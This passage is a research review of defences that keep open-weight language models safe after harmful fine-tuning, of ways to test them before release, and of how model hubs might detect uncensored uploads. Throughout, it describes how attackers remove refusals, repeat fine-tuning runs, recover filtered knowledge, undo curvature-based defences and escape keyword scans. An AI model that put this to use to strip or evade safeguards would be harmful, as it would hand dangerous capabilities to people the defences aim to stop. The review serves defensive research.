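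AntiDote was tested on ten open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned on data that was 20% harmful and 80% harmless, and a classifier then counted its unsafe replies. For Gemma-3-27B, the largest model, 9.8% of replies were unsafe with AntiDote, compared with 44.2% with ordinary safety training and 33.0% with TAR. Its accuracy on the harmless task was 95.3% with AntiDote and 94.1% with ordinary safety training.

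AntiDote improves much less on its best rival, Booster, than on ordinary safety training. Booster is an earlier method that simulates an attack only one step long. Over the ten models, unsafe replies average 7.4% with AntiDote, 9.6% with Booster and 38.6% with ordinary safety training. Sanyal and colleagues say AntiDote consistently gives the lowest rate, but in their own results Booster does marginally better on one of the ten models. Booster also does better when the harmless part of the data consists of school mathematics problems, with 6.5% unsafe replies to AntiDote's 8.8%.

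AntiDote may also be less effective against attacks unlike those used in its training. The hypernetwork produces small adapters, each tailored to the activations from a harmful prompt, whereas a real attacker makes one lasting change that has to work for every prompt and may change all the weights. Sanyal and colleagues set out to defend against an attacker with no fixed method or budget, but the model trains only against attacks that the hypernetwork can produce. Training can run on three professional graphics cards, which makes AntiDote realistic for a small developer.

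### Longer rehearsals

Attacks on open models can run for thousands of steps, but TAR simulates attacks of only 64 steps and Booster simulates only one step. Each update to the defence needs a newly simulated attack, so simulating long attacks would take far too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method called PATCHER to get around this limit.

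TAR treats the attack's total change to the weights as a constant during one update, and PATCHER extends this to many updates. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the result, which gives an attack vector δ. The next 1,000 updates to the defence use that δ. After 15 rounds, the developer has run 4,500 steps of simulated attack and 15,000 of defence. Simulating a fresh 300-step attack for each of those 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million steps.

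Each update reduces the loss

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L measures how badly the model predicts safe replies to harmful prompts. The first term asks for safe replies after the attack, and the second asks for them before it. The tests mostly used α = 0.5. At α = 1, training sometimes became unstable and the model could produce incoherent text.

The paper also explains why longer rehearsals should help. PATCHER updates the weights with an approximate gradient, and the relative error in that gradient is at most about

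η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)]

for small learning rates η. T_test is the length of the real attack and T_train the length of the rehearsal. M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the attacker's and defender's losses can curve, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. Lengthening the rehearsal shrinks the second term, which disappears when T_train equals T_test. The first term stays. It is the cost of pretending that δ wouldn't change if the starting weights did. Reusing δ adds an error that grows with the number of reuses, but it is multiplied by η², so it should be small at first.

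The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Rehearsals of 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly as rehearsals lengthened to 300 steps, then slowly after that. When the developer reused each attack vector for 200 updates, 8.8% of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, succeeded after an attack. The figure rose to 11.0% with 500 updates and 18.2% with 1,000. The main results use 1,000 updates, the least protective of these three settings.

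Those results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, after 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The same attack on a model with ordinary safety training raised the success rate on AdvBench to 56.0%. On Llama3-8B, both rates were higher, at 56.4% with PATCHER and 90.7% with ordinary safety training. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

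How much better PATCHER is depends heavily on which language model judges the replies. The main results use Qwen3-Max to classify replies as harmful or not. The table shows the share of harmful AdvBench requests that succeeded after the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, according to five such judges.

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.1% | 21.9% |
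| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.2% | 20.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19.5% | 14.0% |

PATCHER cuts the success rate by two-thirds when Qwen3-Max is the judge, but by less than a third with any of the other four. The judges roughly agree on the rate for PATCHER but disagree on the rate for the model it is compared with. A student checked 200 of the AdvBench replies by hand and labelled 51 harmful, close to the 54 that Qwen3-Max flagged. This is some evidence for the main result, but one person's labels on 200 replies aren't enough to establish the size of the gap between two methods. PATCHER does better under all five judges, so the direction of the effect seems secure.

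The defence also works unevenly against harmful data from other sources. With one alternative dataset, the attacker's success rate on AdvBench was 37.1%, compared with 70.4% for ordinary training. With another, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%, so the defence made little difference. According to the paper, some changes to the attacker's training settings also weaken PATCHER considerably.

The defense can also make fine-tuning less effective for honest users. Fine-tuning all the weights of the defended model brought it to 29.6% on mathematics problems, but using low-rank adapters at the same learning rate brought it to only 16.6% to 20.0%. This is probably because training a model to ignore small hostile changes to its weights also makes it less responsive to small useful ones. Most people with modest hardware fine-tune models with adapters, so this is a real drawback for an open release.

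### Setting harm against ability

TAR, AntiDote and PATCHER all aim for a model that is still safe after an attack. A self-degrading model meets a weaker requirement, that an attacker can't make it harmful without reducing its general ability. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. By the same arithmetic as in Hu and colleagues' data filter, a step of harmful training with learning rate η changes the ordinary loss by roughly −η(g_h · g_b). If the two gradients point in opposite directions, each such step makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

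*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method for training a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general ability. The developer penalizes any similarity between the directions of the gradients from harmful and ordinary data. The developer also trains the model away from harmful replies, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning to restore them and does more damage in the process. Another term in the training loss keeps the released model useful. Self-degraded defence (SDD) achieves a similar result by teaching the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. Malicious fine-tuning then has to undo that habit, which also reduces general ability.

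In principle, the opposing gradients also protect people who fine-tune on ordinary data. The product g_h · g_b is the same whichever loss the training reduces, so a step that improves ordinary performance should make harmful replies less likely. But this is certain only near the released weights. Gradients change as the weights move, so a defence that works for the first few steps can wear off, as it did in the early self-destructing models.

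An attacker who ruins a copy of an open model still has the original download and can start again with different settings. A self-degrading model therefore delays a determined attacker by making some training runs fail. It may help careless users more. If Guo and colleagues' long adapter training run had wrecked the model's ordinary answers as well as its refusals, a user would have noticed and thrown the model away.

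### Slowing every kind of training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present SpecDef, a method that makes a model hard to train on any data, harmful or harmless, without simulating any attack.

One defense works by raising the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss is ½Lx², where x is a single weight and L is the curvature. One training step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηL. With L = 1 and η = 0.1, each step brings x 10% closer to its best value, zero. With L = 100 and the same learning rate, each step multiplies x by −9, so x overshoots zero and ends up nine times further away. The only remedy is a smaller learning rate, which means more steps.

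For the fastest known method that uses only gradients, the number of steps that guarantees an error below ε is

k = √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. This accelerated bound applies when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Suppose the square root comes to 100, so the guarantee needs 99 steps. Multiplying L by 100 multiplies the square root by 10, and the guarantee now needs 999 steps. A hundredfold increase in curvature therefore buys about ten times the steps. Under the corresponding bound for plain gradient descent on losses of any smooth shape, the number of steps grows with L², so the same increase would buy 10,000 times as many.

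A developer can raise the curvature without changing what the model does. For example, a model that computes y = 3x can be written with two weights as y = a · b · x, where a = 1 and b = 3. Adding 0.001 to a changes the output by 0.1%. If the developer instead sets a to 0.001 and b to 3,000, the output is the same, but adding 0.001 to a doubles it.

SpecDef does this to whole matrices. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix W into the product UΣVᵀ, where U and V amount to rotations and Σ lists the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The developer multiplies the largest singular values by a number α, giving a new list Σ′, and adds a second layer, UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ, directly after the first. The two layers multiply to UΣVᵀ, so every output stays the same. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of a weight matrix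 sets a lower limit on the curvature of the loss, although that limit also depends on how the neighbouring layers line up. Changing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, takes under 15 seconds.

In practice, SpecDef makes an attacker's training fail rather than just take longer, because any learning rate high enough to have an effect breaks the model, and any rate low enough to be stable changes it too little to matter. Rosati and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost its biosecurity knowledge and scored 20.4% on the WMDP questions. Without SpecDef, retraining raised the score above 60% within about 120 steps at the lowest of five learning rates and within about 33 steps at the others. With SpecDef applied to five layers at α = 10,000, every run at every learning rate broke the model, within about 13 steps on average, and the score stayed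 near 20%. They counted a model as broken when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled.

SpecDef has almost no effect on general ability. Even with α at one billion, scores on four standard benchmarks changed by no more than a point. But setting α too low can help the attacker. Under harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, an α of 1,000 let the attacker reach the target in about 33 steps rather than 293, though the model had deteriorated in at least one of the three runs. Breaking the model in every run required an α of one million.

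One large drawback of SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, is that it also blocks harmless training. A law firm that tried to fine-tune such a model on contracts wouldn't accidentally remove its safeguards, but the model wouldn't learn anything about contracts. That might suit a developer who publishes weights only so that people can run the model, but many people download open models to adapt them.

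The other drawback is that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it, as Rosati and colleagues prove under standard assumptions about how neural networks behave. Their result also covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing down training, and the computing resources the attacker needs grow only linearly with the size of the model. They measured those resources on a model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. An α of 100,000 forced the attacker to train a model about four times as large, an α of one million about six times, and an α of ten million about ten times. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

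The defender can raise α a hundredfold for free, while the attacker's model grows only two and a half times. Each increase therefore helps the defender, but not enough to stop anyone with money and expertise. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods are useful for safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, but offer little security against a capable opponent. The methods would delay an amateur, perhaps permanently, but not a state weapons programme.

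The theorem covers methods that protect a model by making harmful training take longer. It may not apply to PATCHER, whose loss depends only on whether the model's replies are safe at the point where an attack ends, not on how long the attack takes. But PATCHER has no guarantee of its own. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking instead at hardware checks and encryption, which would restrict who can run or modify the model. A model with such restrictions would no longer have open weights in the usual sense.

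### Leaving the knowledge out

All these methods start with a model that has learned something dangerous and try to control what happens when someone tries to extract it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes filtering dangerous material out of the data used in pretraining, the stage when a language model first learns from an enormous collection of text. The weights don't respond to a harmful update in any special way, so an attacker can remove the refusals as easily as before, but the model hasn't learned the answers.

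If a model's training data was well filtered, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge by finding accurate technical text, preparing it, and training the model on enough of it to be useful. A few hundred examples of a model agreeing to help are enough to undo many safeguards, but they contain very little virology. Filtering also protects against direct edits to the weights that remove refusals, because such edits can't restore facts the model never learned. SpecDef doesn't slow these edits, since they involve no training.

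Filtering still only delays an attacker who has relevant text. When Rosati and colleagues retrained a heavily filtered model, it exceeded 60% on the biosecurity questions after about 126 steps at their highest learning rate, compared with 10 for an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than their training data. The filtered model also scored 40.8% before any retraining, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned some of the subject despite the filtering.

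The developer has to decide on filtering before pretraining begins, because applying it to a finished model means repeating pretraining. By comparison, SpecDef takes seconds, and PATCHER took a few hours on a small model. Filtering also suits only dangers that depend on specialized facts. A model needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening letter or a fraudulent email, and a developer can't filter out the ability to write persuasive letters without losing much of what makes the model useful. Even after filtering, a capable model may be able to explain a dangerous document that someone pastes into the prompt.

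## Testing that resistance before the weights are released

A developer can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so it has to look for weaknesses before release by attacking its own model. The result depends heavily on how hard the developer tries to break the model.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that claims about a model's defences should state which changes to the weights they are meant to withstand. Safe ratings usually handle the same problem with similarly narrow claims. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

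A useful claim of resistance also states how much fine-tuning the attacker can do, which researchers often measure in training steps or examples. Casper and colleagues report that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best resistance found by independent testers lasts around several hundred steps. The different units may explain part of this gap, because one step can use many examples. At 20 examples per step, 10,000 examples make only 500 steps. But TAR's developers claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, so units can't explain the whole gap.

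The number of fine-tuning steps is also a poor guide to an attack's time and expense. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data might take an attacker longer, but nobody has established how much longer. A developer could better judge who the defence could stop from a budget stated in money, skill and data.

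### Running the same attack again

Qi and colleagues retested two defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. They mostly used attacks that the developers claimed the defences could withstand, but small changes to the test were enough to reverse the results.

For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the developers' own model, code and data, but shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. In some settings, the worst of the five results was about as harmful as for a model with no defence. TAR did little better. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed to restore the model's biosecurity knowledge and that a third restored it only partly, to about 45% on the WMDP questions. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three exceeded 60% at least once, close to the original model's score.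 The developers' figures fell within the range of these repeated runs but didn't show how much the results varied.

An attacker can repeat a failed run and keep only the best result. If each run has a one-in-four chance of success, five runs have a 76% chance of producing at least one success. Reporting only the average result obscures this risk, and it can also obscure a lack of variety in the attacks. About seven in ten of the attacks in TAR's biosecurity tests were variations on one method and one dataset, so the average mostly reflects resistance to that method.

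The way testers ask the questions also affects the score. The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any attack. A second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions, a problem the original tests hadn't measured.

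They also found that further training on unrelated text could largely restore the missing knowledge. TAR had evidently left the knowledge in the model but made it hard to reach. So when a model scores low on dangerous questions, an attacker may still be able to recover the answers from it instead of supplying them from elsewhere.

### Searching for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that researchers could compare models and defences under the same attacks. They tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

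The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Two involved fine-tuning on harmless data, six involved fine-tuning on harmful data, and one altered the model's internal activations as it ran. An automated search tried 40 sets of training settings for each combination of model and tampering method, for a total of 7,560 trials.

Hossain and colleagues measured both harm and ability after each attack. For harm, they used StrongREJECT, which scores replies to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 based on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. A high score doesn't show that the instructions would work. For ability, they used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. From each set of 40 trials, they reported the most harmful result in which the MMLU-Pro score had fallen by no more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that started at 0.45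 had to score at least 0.405.

Without this limit, the search can find models that comply with every request but retain little knowledge. One search that maximized the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model looks dangerous on a test of refusals but would be little help to anyone planning an attack.

Even with the limit, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one method, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning all averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which was best. Some models also had little protection to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

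Among the defended models, TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit then applied to this lower starting score. Because StrongREJECT also gives lower scores to vague and unconvincing replies, some of TAR's apparent safety may come from the model being worse at answering questions in general.

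CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless text differently, preserved the model's general ability but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks, with harmfulness reaching 0.87 in the worst case. It helped somewhat after harmless fine-tuning, when average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune or SDD, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

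SDD's failure is the most informative, because SDD is a self-degrading defence, meant to make the model lose general ability if it is trained to be harmful. The 10% limit excludes any attack that greatly reduces that ability, yet the search still found attacks that made the model harmful while preserving it. Evidently, SDD doesn't make harmful training reduce general ability under every set of training settings.

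Greater size seems to offer little protection. In a more limited search on two larger models, harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than those for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. These tests used 30 trials and only one or two kinds of attack, and many of today's leading open models are far larger.

TamperBench's results apply to defences that try to preserve refusals. Hossain and colleagues didn't test AntiDote, PATCHER, SEAM, SpecDef or models trained on filtered data. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that tampering without training could substantially increase harmful replies, even from models with safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

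### People who aren't trying very hard

A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still protect a model from careless fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster and a second implementation of TAR against a much weaker attack, a short training run on almost entirely harmless data. They tuned the attack against the undefended model, adjusted each defence to resist it, and then searched again for the best attack on the defended model.

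Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, leaving the attack with almost no effect, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Full-strength fine-tuning raised harmfulness to at least 0.82 against every defence tested, however it was tuned.

The weak attack resembles what might happen if a company fine-tuned a model on customer conversations without noticing that a few contained abuse or dangerous advice. It is harsher than an accident in one respect, because the search chose the most damaging training settings, while a careless user would normally choose settings that suit the task. Booster's result on Qwen therefore suggests that a developer could prevent much accidental damage, and could also frustrate a casual attacker who tries a recipe once and gives up.

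The Llama result shows that it is much less certain to work on another model. Qi and colleagues also found that RepNoise lost much of its protection after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, although they used examples already known to weaken safeguards.

The developer also has to decide how much ability to give up for this protection. Even after tuning, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the original score. TamperBench would reject an attack that lowered the score that much. A developer worried mainly about accidents may do better to publish a good set of safety examples with the weights, since Guo and colleagues repaired accidental damage with as few as ten examples.

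### Measuring during the attack

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead test the model every 100 steps while harmful fine-tuning is under way. They define safety at step t as the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance score at that step is

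TRS(t) = Safety(t) · Capability(t)

and the *tamper resistance integral* adds the scores up over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published values lie between 0 and 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must have divided the integral by the length of the attack, which turns it into an average.

Two hypothetical models each start a 500-step attack with a safety of 0.75 and end it at 0.3, while capability stays at 0.6. The first model's safety collapses after 400 steps and the second's after 50. A test at the end gives both a score of 0.18. Averaged over the whole attack, the first scores about 0.40 and the second about 0.21, because the first stayed safe for longer.

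Multiplying safety by capability at each step and averaging the results gives a high score only to a model that is safe and capable at the same time. If a model scores 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for capability during half the attack, and the reverse during the other half, both scores average 0.5. Multiplying those averages gives 0.25, even though the model was never both safe and useful. Averaging the step-by-step products gives 0.09.

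Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models, and TAR came last. It scored 0.145 in their results table and 0.161 in their text, while an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316. TAR averaged 0.917 on safety but 0.144 on capability. The safety score is suspiciously high, because a model that guessed would score 0.75. TAR got only about 8% of the questions right, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer.

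Small differences in this ranking mean little, since each test used only 100 questions. A Llama model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for the undefended model. The undefended model also came from a slightly newer Llama release. A high score also doesn't necessarily show resistance to tampering, because a model that never learned much biology scores well for safety throughout.

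An average over the attack mainly measures delay. It is less informative about the model the attacker ends up with, because an attacker can save copies along the way and keep the best one. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models don't decline steadily and sometimes recover for a while, so a test at the end can miss the most dangerous copy. A developer who tests at regular intervals can find that copy and report its result alongside the average.

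### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone could remove the model's refusals and tried to estimate how dangerous the result would be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

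Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, using the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They first made a version that almost never refused requests but was still as capable in general. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and kept all of these weights private.

OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

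The cybersecurity version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model in the comparison completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

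OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge by roughly halving the amount of biology-related material in its pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues saw no effect from this when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data hadn't been filtered this way. The result is weak evidence against data filtering in general, because half of a large body of biology text may still be enough to learn from. But it shows why a developer should test a filtered model instead of assuming the filter worked.

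According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would give people a more dangerous biology model than they could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

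This second question is reasonable for a single release but risky as a general rule. If every developer is allowed to publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last one, open models can cross any risk threshold through a series of small steps. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

OpenAI's tests could have underestimated the danger because the specialist training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The model also had only basic tools, and Wallace and colleagues didn't try further pretraining on the biology text that had been filtered out. Even so, their approach is more useful for a release decision than testing whether the model refuses harmful requests, because it doesn't depend on refusals, which TamperBench suggests would fail. In March 2026,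 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported attacking it with fine-tuning before release.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model much closer to the frontier. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company wanted to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

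Z.ai admits in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The table shows the company's own results, with its previous model and two leading closed models for comparison. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and the other two tests measure whether it can exploit them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
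|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The company said it had spent the two weeks on safety evaluation and hardening (IlSoftware.it, *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, 2026). The model card lists 16 capability benchmarks but no safety tests and no results for a tampered copy. It therefore doesn't show how much the hardening achieved or whether it would survive fine-tuning. If the hardening mainly taught the model to refuse more requests, TamperBench gives little reason to expect it to survive.

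The delay may have done more good by giving defenders a head start. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Maintainers can fix a flaw before attackers get the model that found it, but two weeks isn't long to write a fix and get everyone to install it.

Casper and colleagues recommend letting a small group use a model first, which can also reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. But vetted security partners are unlikely to behave like the people the developer is most worried about, so it still has to run its own worst-case attacks to learn what those people could do. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how anyone modified or used the model once the weights were public.

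GLM-5.3 also shows how hard it is to choose the budget for such a test. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training. That training more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench, whereas the cybersecurity training that Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss hardly helped. Z.ai has expertise that most attackers lack and may have spent far more than they could. But a developer that had tested GLM-5.2 with a modest amount of extra training could easily have concluded that more training would barely improve the model.

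## Scanning modified models uploaded to public hubs

If safeguards can't survive determined fine-tuning, the next chance to catch a harmful model comes when someone uploads it. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models by July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). A hub that wants to find the harmful ones has to start with checks that take almost no time or compute, and save more intensive checks for uploads that still look suspicious.

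### Malicious files and harmful weights

Hubs already scan uploads, but mainly for malicious code. Some older model files are packages of Python objects, and loading one can run any program hidden inside. Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and for suspicious instructions in these older files. The newer safetensors format is safer because it holds only numbers and their labels. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) notes that safetensors has been the most common format since about mid-2023.

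A malware scan can't detect a missing safeguard. A model that gives detailed answers about explosives can pass the scan because its harmful behavior comes from the values of its weights, which malware scanners don't evaluate.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that Hugging Face doesn't proactively restrict uncensored models and steps in only when users report them. Of the 11,598 models on the site that the researchers classified as uncensored, 16.5% carried a label warning that they weren't for all audiences.

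### Names, descriptions and family trees

Many uploaders advertise that they have removed a model's safeguards, because their audience searches for such models. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored" and "unsafe". He excluded image generators, speech systems and other unrelated types, which left 8,608 repositories in September 2025, when the site hosted over 2 million models.

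This kind of search uses only text, so it takes almost no computation per model. But it picks up harmless models. One of Sokhansanj's search terms was "role-play", which describes many games and chatbots whose makers left the safeguards intact. It also misses any uploader who chooses a bland name and writes no description.

Lin and colleagues infer more from the same descriptions by also looking at related models and datasets. A description may not mention safeguards but may name the parent model and the training dataset. If the parent is uncensored and the dataset is full of toxic replies, the model is probably uncensored too. The team built a graph of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, linking each one to any others it was made from.

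Each model or dataset v starts with a list of numbers h_v that summarizes its description and stated origins. A neural network then updates it from its neighbours:

h′_v = Σ α_vu · W · h_u

The sum runs over the neighbours u. W is a matrix learned in training, and α_vu is a learned weight that sets how much neighbour u counts. A final layer turns h′_v into a probability that the model is uncensored.

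On 2,436 labelled models, half of them uncensored, this method was right 98.9% of the time. A language model that read each description by itself was right 85.4% of the time, and a plain keyword search 74.2%. Lin and colleagues also give 74.2% as the keyword search's recall, which normally means the share of uncensored models found. That doesn't fit with the precision they report, so the figure must be an average over both classes and can't be used to work out how many uncensored models the search missed.

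The labels also came from descriptions, so the 98.9% mostly measures agreement with what uploaders and developers wrote. The method misclassified Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored, apparently because its description warns of unpredictable outputs. It also has little information to use when an upload has no description and lists no related models.

Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks safeguards for any reason. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is an early Mistral model that never had any. Their count of 11,598 uncensored models therefore includes more than just models whose safeguards someone removed.

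### Finding the parent

The more precise checks compare an upload with the model it came from. The upload's description usually names this parent model, but the name may be wrong or missing. A configuration file narrows down the possible parents because it records the architecture, but only 5,294 of the 11,598 models had one.

A *lineage test* checks whether one model was made from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) starts by assuming that the two models were trained from separate random weights. It then calculates a p-value, the probability that the models would be at least as similar as they are if that assumption were true.

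The calculation compares the real pair with simulated copies that would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. One way to make such a copy is to reorder the units inside a layer, along with their connections, which changes the file but not the model's outputs. If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one has no reason to resemble unit 17 in the other, and the real order should match no better than a shuffled one. Fine-tuning leaves the order alone, so a parent and its derivative match far better unshuffled. With simple counting,

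p = (1 + copies at least as similar as the real pair) / (1 + all copies)

With 999 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

The paper tested all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked when one model had gone through long fine-tuning. The p-values are exact under the paper's assumptions, so a hub can choose its false positive rate in advance, which few other checks allow. But if a hub compared each upload with 1,000 possible parents and counted any p-value of 0.001 or less as a match, it would get about one false match on average for every unrelated upload. It would need a much stricter threshold or a short list of candidates.

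A match proves that two models are related, but not which came first or whether fine-tuning removed any safeguards. The test also can't identify a parent that isn't on the hub. A new model trained from scratch on another model's answers may pick up some of its behavior, but the test will correctly show that the two have separate origins.

Merged models are harder because they have several parents. If two fine-tunes differ from the same original by ΔA and ΔB, averaging their weights gives a model that differs from the original by ½ΔA + ½ΔB. If the first change removed the refusals and the second taught the model French, comparing the merged model with the original shows a mixture of half of each change. A second test in the same paper helps by matching units by their activations, and it can identify which components of two models share an origin even when the architectures differ. Its results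 are not exact p-values, though they behaved like p-values in experiments.

### Comparing weights with the parent

Once it knows the parent, a hub can subtract the parent's weights from the upload's. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this means reading two 16-gigabyte files, and it doesn't require running either model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measure the size of the change as

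100 · ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where W is one of the parent's weight matrices, ΔW is the difference, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Zero means that nobody changed that matrix. A larger number shows how much someone changed it, but not what the change does.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried to interpret the change from its largest directions. They took the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They then ran a million conversations through each of three well-known chat models and collected the ones that lined up most and least with each direction. A language model summarized what those conversations had in common.

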